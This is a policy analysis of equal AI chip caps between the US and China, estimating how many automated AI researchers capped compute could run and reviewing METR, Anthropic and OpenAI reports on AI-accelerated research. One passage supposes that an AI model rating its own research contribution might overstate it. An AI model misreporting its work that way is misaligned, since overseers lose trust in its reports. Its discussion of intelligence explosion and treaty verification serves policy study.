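# Automated AI research under equal chip caps: turning capped compute into research labour, and what it does to parity between states

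## What does an equal cap on AI chips equalise between states?

A chip cap is a treaty limit on the AI computing hardware that a state may hold or use. This hardware is mostly graphics chips of the kind Nvidia designs, and a company needs thousands of them to build a leading AI model. The chips are one of the few things in AI that rival governments could count, because they are expensive, come from a narrow supply chain and sit in data centres that inspectors can visit. If the United States and China agreed to the same limit, neither could win by acquiring more chips than the other. The deal would resemble the equal ceilings on missile launchers that Washington and Moscow negotiated during the Cold War.

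Two states with identical stocks of chips can improve their AI at quite different speeds, because what a chip accomplishes depends on the software that runs on it and the people who write that software. Comparing the two states becomes harder still once AI systems can do AI research, because a state can then use chips for work that used to require people.

No chip cap is in force. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) counts neither as arms control, because both lack any means of verification or enforcement. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times,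 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The US is therefore currently trying to keep the two countries' chip stocks unequal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. If he is right, any cap China signs will have to make the two countries equal in some respect, and negotiators will have to decide which.

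### What goes into a better model

Four inputs go into a better AI model. Compute is the computing power that AI work uses. Algorithms are the model's design, its training procedure and the techniques that let it answer with less calculation. Data is the material a model learns from, which now includes practice problems with checkable answers as well as text and code. Research labour is the work of thinking up changes to the algorithms and data, testing them, and choosing what to test next. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, observed in August 2026 that most models of research automation split this labour into software engineering and "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

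Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and methods on unchanged hardware. A new method that halves the compute needed for a given result is as useful for that purpose as doubling the chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by 22 academics and industry researchers, stress that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A chip cap therefore restricts the slower source of improvement, hardware, but still allows software progress.

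Compute has three uses. Training compute produces a new model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually at smaller scale, before a full training run. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether to answer customers or to do research. For the most part, the same chips can do all three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the things governments would still have to develop. A state with a fixed stock of chips must therefore divide it among these uses, and two states under the same cap can divide theirs differently.

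*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rival AI programmes, illustrates how much a state's division of its compute could matter. The model divides compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In it, a leading lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a state that gave all its compute to research would progress twice as fast as an otherwise identical state that gave a quarter, even though both complied with an equal cap. Gan's figures are scenario inputs, not estimates.

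### What a cap fixes and what it leaves free

Proposals differ in what they would limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a cap on the compute used to develop each AI system. States would prohibit any system whose development took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would regulate systems above 10^21. The draft treaty does not limit how many chips a state owns. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but only so that others could check the limit on systems. A state with ten times its rival's chips could therefore train ten times as many models at the ceiling, or run ten times as many experiments and copies, and still comply.

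Article III of Miotti's draft treaty recognises that dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time" because of better algorithms, and it commits the parties to meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The draft also bans human-level AI, however much compute it uses. How quickly any compute threshold in such a treaty becomes outdated depends on research that the threshold does not restrict.

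Later proposals would control the hardware itself. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would move almost all their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect, and auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went there too. In Gan's summary, training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would become transparent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which would bar clusters larger than about 16 H100-equivalents (the H100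 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick) outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms could keep improving AI under the hardware limits.

A workable cap has to specify processing power, because chips vary. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. A thousand H200s provide less compute than a thousand of the best American chips. Once the cap is set in processing power, counting is fairly tractable. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access to data centres could start at once. They treat establishing what the chips are doing as a separate and harder job, and they name algorithmic progress among the core difficulties.

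An equal cap fixes only one input out of four. It does not limit algorithms, data, the number and quality of researchers, or how each state divides its compute among uses. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) contrast chips, which are physical and countable, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and hard to control. Treaties cap chips because they are easier to control, and we can infer little from that about how much they contribute to a state's AI strength.

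Some critics take this as a reason to drop the arms-control approach altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence policy institute, faults both Washington and Beijing for treating AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states are really competing over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This objection is weaker against a chip cap, which does count an input, than against a cap on "AI weapons". It still applies in part, because a chip cap does not cover talent, and a state with better chip factories could rebuild faster than its rival if the treaty collapsed.

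### Equal chips, equal capability, equal breakout time

Parity between treaty parties can mean having the same chips, equally capable models, or the same breakout time. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to reach a decisive or forbidden capability. Parties that are equal on one of these measures can be very unequal on another.

Suppose States A and B each hold one million identical chips, and State A's methods reach any given level of capability with half the compute that State B's methods need. If training a model at the permitted level takes State B 100 million chip-days, State B has to run all its chips for 100 days, while State A needs only 50. If both train for 100 days, State A ends up with the better model. To give State B the same capability in the same time, the treaty would have to allow it two million chips, so the caps would no longer be equal.

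Now suppose that State A holds back, so the two states have equal chips and deploy equally capable models. Then the treaty fails, and each state tries to build a forbidden system that needs ten times as much compute as the permitted one. State B needs 1,000 days of its full chip stock, while State A needs 500 because its methods are better. Those methods are an example of overhang, which means unused compute or banned techniques that a state could use immediately if an agreement failed. A chip count would not reveal this overhang, and the deployed models might not either.

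*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a state outside an agreement that starts well behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and so reaches roughly equal footing with the leading signatories. That follows only if the outsider also has the leaders' methods; State B, for example, would still be behind by a factor of two. The same paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI on the physical part of breakout time. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest build of any frontier data centre so far took about four. Construction delays training for a state that must build first, but not for one that already holds its full quota.

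In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. The follower starts six months behind, roughly Scher and colleagues' estimate of how far China's best company trails the United States. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because diffusion fades as the gap closes, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Equal chips therefore leave the initial gap in capability but cut the leader's time to respond by almost two-thirds. Gan calculates that deterring a secret advance would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

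The time a follower needs to catch up can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's scenario, two countries both pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheats after one year of compliance needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.74. A hard chip cap would stop this compute growth, but software progress under the cap could still shorten the catch-up time, since better methods get more out of the same chips.

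These results come from one calibration, which takes its main targets from judgements in an AI Futures Project scenario, and they also depend on what counts as a successful breakout. In one of Gan's runs, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout succeeded if a temporary lead is usable, for instance in a military confrontation, but failed if only the final milestone counts. Parties that want equal breakout times must therefore first agree on which capability they are timing, whereas they can count chips without such an agreement. A leader may want equal breakout times and a follower equal chips, and both can describe their demand as equality.

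### When chips can buy research labour

All this holds when the researchers are human. Their labour is a separate input from chips. A state has a limited number of capable AI researchers, training more takes years, and limiting hardware doesn't change how many it has. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies employ thousands of them. A state with more or better researchers keeps that advantage under an equal cap.

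An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research work a human researcher would otherwise do, and it runs on inference compute. Once such systems work well, a state can buy research labour with chips. The natural unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output over the same time. The number of researcher-equivalents that one chip can sustain with a state's best model is its researchers per chip. Total labour is then roughly

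human researchers + (chips running automated researchers × researchers per chip).

Chan and colleagues think the second term could become very large. If AI systems reached expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

That sum supports two opposed expectations about equally capped states. One is that talent gaps shrink. If State A has 5,000 human researchers and State B has 1,000, and each sets aside 100,000 chips that sustain one researcher-equivalent apiece, their totals are 105,000 and 101,000. State A's five-to-one advantage in people shrinks to a 4 percent advantage in research labour, so an equal cap on chips is nearly an equal cap on research labour. A state that trails in talent would have good reason to want such a treaty.

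The other expectation is that the first state to automate pulls away. If State A has automated and State B has not, State A has a total of 105,000 researchers and State B has 1,000. State A can use its head start to improve its models, and better models may let it run more researchers on each of its capped chips. At two researchers per chip, its total rises to 205,000, and it keeps a lead of about two to one even after State B automates at one researcher per chip. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one through an intelligence explosion, their term for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They add that the spread of technology between countries could help to preserve the balance.

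More research labour may not speed up progress proportionally, because chips running automated researchers cannot also run experiments. The Institute for Progress allows that even full automation might only keep AI improving at its present rate, in which case neither expectation would come true in a dramatic form. Otherwise, the outcome depends largely on when each state automates and on its software. If two states automated within weeks of each other and had similar models, the difference between their human workforces would come to matter less. A state that automated a year earlier, or kept a model that could do more research per chip, would have an advantage that its rival could not remove by holding the same number of chips.

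## How many researchers can a fixed stock of chips run?

The examples above assumed that one chip sustains one researcher-equivalent. Estimates of the real figure start from tokens, the pieces of text (usually a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes. A model also reasons by writing tokens, so the number it writes is a crude measure of how much thinking it has done. If we know how many tokens a developer's chips can generate in a day, and how many a model needs to do one researcher's work for a day, we can divide:

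researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Dividing again by the number of chips gives researchers per chip.

### The token arithmetic

Chan and colleagues do this sum for OpenAI in the supplement to their paper. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day, counting only its inference compute. For the tokens in a researcher-day they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks by Wijk and colleagues, on which models wrote an average of about 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So

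10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about twenty million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range from 2 × 10^6 to 2 × 10^8. When their main text speaks of "at least millions" of top researchers, it is using the bottom of that range.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025), which estimates OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI had an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from usage. ChatGPT sent an estimated four billion messages a day at four thousand tokens each, or 16 trillion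 tokens. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that calls the models gives 20 trillion. The paper's median estimate is 19 trillion.

They also convert tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. At that rate OpenAI could run 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million, and the workforce falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two, they estimate a median of seven million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

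Epoch's seven million and Chan and colleagues' twenty million count somewhat different things. Epoch's workers do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025, in any occupation. Chan and colleagues count expert AI researchers, so their estimate assumes a system that does not exist yet. Their workforce is larger because, although they start from about half as many tokens, they allot only half a million to each researcher-day, whereas Epoch's medians imply about 2.7 million per worker.

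Epoch's median works out to about 15 workers per chip across 480,000 chips, with an interval from just under one to more than 600. That range is too wide to be much use to a treaty negotiator. Even its low end, 400,000 workers, would be forty times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch counts as employees of the leading AI labs, many of whom are not researchers.

### How far to trust the twenty million

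The tenfold margin covers only the number of tokens in a researcher-day, so it does not allow for error in Chan and colleagues' assumption that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's. Larger models need more computation per token. Epoch's figure of 100 to 600 billion operations per token is based on the assumption that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, at two operations per parameter. If an expert-level system were ten times as large and also wrote ten times as many tokens to finish a task, the same chips would run 200,000 researchers instead of twenty million. Even if the first such system were very expensive to run, it might not stay expensive for long. Emberson and Roodman, in a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance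 has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

The benchmark token count is a weaker basis for the estimate. Models used half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, but they might need a different number to match eight hours of human work. METR (2026) points out that AI agents beat humans on this benchmark at small budgets but fell behind at large ones. Benchmark tasks also have a clear score and a clean starting point, which real research often lacks.

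OpenAI's usage figures, published in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), offer a rough check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, by mid-August the median researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on tokens, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Together, these figures suggest something like $200 per agent-workday, whereas half a million tokens at GPT-5's price of $10 per million would cost $5. If $200 is nearer the truth, the same chips would run about one-fortieth as many researchers, some 500,000 instead of twenty million, or about one per chip.

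This check could easily be wrong by several times. It divides a median by an organisation-wide average, and heavy users pull average spending well above the median. The $600 that Fortune (2026) describes as computing costs is calculated at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers, which may differ from OpenAI's own costs. Staff who do not pay for their tokens may also waste them. An agent-workday measures how long agents worked, and they may have done more or less in that time than a human researcher would have. Still, the gap between $5 and $200 is a good reason to treat twenty million as near the top of what present costs would support.

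The sum also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute is available for research, but Epoch's usage-based count of 20 trillion tokens a day consists of tokens that customers were using. To turn that compute into research labour, OpenAI would have to stop serving customers, and a state would have to accept the lost revenue and services or order the company to bear them. A government that believed its security depended on AI research might do that. It could also move training and experiment chips to inference. Epoch estimates that OpenAI has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 44 percent of them for inference, so moving the rest would more than double the workforce but leave no chips for testing ideas. When METR set agents to improve the training of a small model, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and the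 agents could have managed with fewer experiments.

Epoch assumes that chips running models achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, and notes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, often limits how fast a model generates text when it is working with long documents. A treaty that caps only processing power could therefore leave two states with equal processing power generating tokens at different rates, if one state's chips have faster memory.

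### More copies or better copies

Better software can increase the research labour each chip provides in two ways. Efficiency improvements let a new system roughly match the old one with less compute, so the same chips run more copies. Capability improvements let a new system do tasks the old one could not, or do the same tasks better, so each copy contributes more.

If inference becomes twice as efficient, a chip runs twice as many automated researchers. Gains in capability are harder to convert into a headcount, and Chan and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to weigh the two kinds of progress against each other. Their model assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call "potentially questionable". This could understate the value of capability, since an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not match one genius. If so, a modest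 gain in capability could be worth more than a large gain in efficiency.

Standard economic models of research add up all labour into one total, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and builds a model around the objection. His example is that, under the standard models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

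Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, each of which needs doing. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can do. Human researchers do the rest. Doing one task very well only partly makes up for neglecting another, and a task elasticity, written ε here, measures how far it can. Tadepalli sets ε at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. (This is not the elasticity σ between research labour and experiment compute, which comes up later.) If a state has L human researchers, enough chips to sustain X researcher-equivalents on the automated tasks, and AI that can do a share a of all tasks, its research capacity R is

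R = [a^(1/ε) × X^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)^(1/ε) × L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

However many chips the state has, R cannot rise above L ÷ (1−a)^(1/(1−ε)), because human researchers still have to do the tasks that are not automated. With half the tasks automated, that ceiling is about six times the human workforce.

The formula applies until the automated share reaches X ÷ (L + X). Above that point, AI can do so many tasks that the chips are spread thinly across them, so people do some of those tasks too and research capacity is L + X. The previous section's sum of human and automated researchers therefore holds only when automation is nearly complete. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to State B's 1,000 human and 100,000 automated researchers from that section, then doubles efficiency.

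| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research capacity with 100,000 researcher-equivalents | With 200,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,500 | 5,600 | 3% |
| 90% | 68,000 | 104,000 | 52% |
| 99% | 101,000 | 200,000 | 98% |

When AI can do half of research tasks, 100,000 automated researchers add about as much research capacity as 4,500 extra people, and doubling their number adds almost nothing. When it can do 99 percent, each automated researcher adds as much as one extra person. Two states with the same chip cap and the same number of copies per chip could therefore have very different research capacity if one state's model can do a few more kinds of task.

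Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share indirectly, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer, and that longer tasks become rarer at the rate found in METR's test suite. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that humans still do. A state that had automated 50 percent of its research would reach 80 percent after one doubling and 92 percent after two. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to growing compute. If a cap held compute fixed, the same software progress would double the horizon in a little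 over nine months.

Efficiency has improved at a comparable speed, though the evidence is weaker. Tadepalli's main source is a study of the prices of openly available models, which found that, after allowing for better hardware, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year. That is well below the 13-fold annual fall in overall costs cited above, which covers other tests and includes hardware gains that would not give a state extra compute under a cap on processing power. Pooling the study with estimates from model training, Tadepalli gets about 2.5-fold a year. The sources' estimates differ widely, though, and one that counts only improvements that would work equally well at any scale of compute is about 9 percent a year.

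Tadepalli then considers whether automated research could keep accelerating with chips and staff both fixed, and finds that it could only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Across 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within their uncertainty, both improve fast enough in 49 percent, and efficiency is the slower of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are too weak and come from years when AI did little of the research.

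The model also includes only inference compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would hold back all these researchers. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency on that task, though some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the fastest progress. And because it assumes that some tasks always stay with humans, it does not describe full automation, where the human workforce would stop mattering and the ceiling would disappear.

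### Halving the cap

Suppose a treaty allows a state one million chips. It gives 100,000 of them to automated researchers, at one researcher-equivalent per chip, so it has an automated workforce of 100,000. The parties then agree to halve the cap, and the state keeps dividing its chips in the same proportions, which leaves 50,000 for automated researchers. If better software has meanwhile doubled researchers per chip, the workforce is

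50,000 × 2 = 100,000,

exactly as before. The state has given up half its chips and none of its automated research labour.

At the 3.2-fold annual improvement in Tadepalli's main source, software would double the number of researchers per chip in about seven months. At the pooled rate, doubling would take nine months. At 9 percent a year, it would take about eight years, and the halved cap would restrict the state for that long. All these rates come from a period when compute and research staff were growing fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. Progress under a tight cap could therefore be slower than in any forecast that extrapolates the faster rates.

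Doubling the number of researchers per chip would not fully offset halving the chips, because the state would also have half as many chips for experiments and for training its next model. Software that reduces the compute needed to run models does not automatically reduce the compute needed for experiments. The effect of the cut also depends on how much of the research is automated. In the table, a state whose AI can do half of all research tasks loses about 3 percent of its capacity when its automated workforce falls from 200,000 to 100,000, even with no software progress. If its AI can do 99 percent of tasks, it loses half. A cut in chips slows research labour most once AI does nearly all of it, and by then better software may be making up for the lost workers.

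### Why headcount overstates output

Twenty million researchers would not make progress twenty million times as fast as one, because some would duplicate each other's work, and a second team that makes the same discovery adds nothing. Economists' growth models account for this by assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, which is less than two. Under a square-root rule, like the one Gan's model uses for research compute, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast.

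In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that even a discount like this is too generous, because it implies that a state with enough researchers could reach any speed of progress. His example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Extra engineers cannot start the second round before the first ends.

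Some calculations in an AI experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a state run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten this wait. Training runs at the frontier can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. An equal cap on total processing power therefore does not equalise speed, because a state with fewer, faster chips could finish a sequence of experiments sooner than a rival with more, slower ones.

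The other bottleneck is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from results as they come in, and fit their discoveries together. Trammell argues that the supply of useful research effort is therefore the smaller of the number of researchers and the number that current tools and organisation can keep productively busy. He calls those tools "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

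If parallelization technology improves as fast as the automated workforce grows, additional researchers keep their value. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up research permanently without making it keep accelerating. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why existing models ignore parallelization. If the workforce grows a thousandfold in a few years, parallelization could become the tighter limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which credits Trammell for the idea, suggests that a fast-growing AI workforce would take the easily divided tasks first, so each additional task would be harder to divide than the last.

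Automated researchers have some advantages over people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many of them can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. This is a further source of inequality between two capped states, since one may be able to keep a million automated researchers busy and the other only ten thousand.

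METR has some early evidence of how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish. Even when an agent can improve a program more cheaply than a human can on a $1,000 budget, running it twice gives less than twice the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only the easier improvements, and the first run finds most of them. Humans work more slowly but can find harder improvements, so they overtake the agent as the budget grows.

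METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Estimates from two prolific contributors suggested that each 1 percent improvement takes a human about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated that the best of them were better value than people for at most the first $3,000, and some older models found no real improvement. METR describes the human figure as highly uncertain, and one contest over one small model is weak evidence about research at a leading company. METR also did not measure how much faster a thousand agents can get through the same problem than ten, which is what matters most for a state with a very large automated workforce. Trammell proposes testing this on the same contest by giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed period and finding the point at which additional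 agents mostly repeat each other's work.

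## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

The calculation of researchers per chip assumes an AI system that can replace an expert researcher. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have one, but both use AI to do a growing share of their research work under human direction. The evidence on how much this speeds them up comes from the companies themselves and from a few outsiders who have inspected their data or tested their models.

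### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The newest figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on training compute, staffing and model performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

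METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration.

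METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 times.

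This looks like the kind of progress that a chip cap would not affect, but METR's finding covers only training compute, not the inference and experiment compute that AI assistants use. If Anthropic got part of its speed-up by giving agents more chips each month, a state with a fixed stock of chips could copy that only by taking chips from other uses.

Anthropic's own estimates had been somewhat lower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. In the card for Haiku 5.5, the figure was 1.7. METR explained that its estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

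The result depends heavily on those unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The Institute for Progress reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Both are compatible with METR's estimate, since a developer can use a model for research long before releasing it. A foreign government that could test only released models might therefore miss a rival's acceleration for months.

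Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it a little less likely that they overstated what the hidden evidence shows.

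The most dramatic number in METR's report, and the weakest, comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, finding problems with its sample size, framing and questions.

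Even an accurate poll of researchers' productivity would not show how much their gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times, and offers the guess that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If Anthropic's staff really did become 12 times as productive while progress doubled, the true figure lies between these estimates, but the polls are too unreliable to settle it. How far extra research labour speeds up progress when chips are fixed is a separate dispute, and a more important one for a treaty.

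### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its own research and development (R&D) its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

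Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across laboratories. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figure, but it might inflate the rise less, unless Anthropic changed the rating model or its staff began recording their work differently.

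A larger difficulty is converting the index into research labour. Tadepalli's formula from the previous section depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do. If that share is 26 percent, research capacity cannot exceed about 2.2 times the human workforce, however many chips a state has. If it is 90 percent, the limit is more than 360 times. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, since people still do part of the work at AL3 and supervise at AL4. But the range is so wide that two states could publish the same index score and have very different amounts of research labour.

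Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is far fewer than the millions of automated researchers that a leading developer could run by the token arithmetic, and people direct most of the agents' work. The Institute for Progress cites a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI R&D tasks by 2032. In Tadepalli's model, doubling the number of agents nearly doubles research capacity at about that level of automation.

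On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases this on its own measurements, in which an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A system that needs this much help is useful, but it is hard to count it as one researcher-equivalent.

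OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents wrote by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category grew between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Attendance fell at the office hours some internal teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people currently decide what needs doing while several agents take on limited pieces of it.

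Researchers at OpenAI now run more experiments each than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a great deal. The increase therefore doesn't show what agents alone would do for a state with capped compute. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest flagship, still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

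### Open-ended questions and scored tasks

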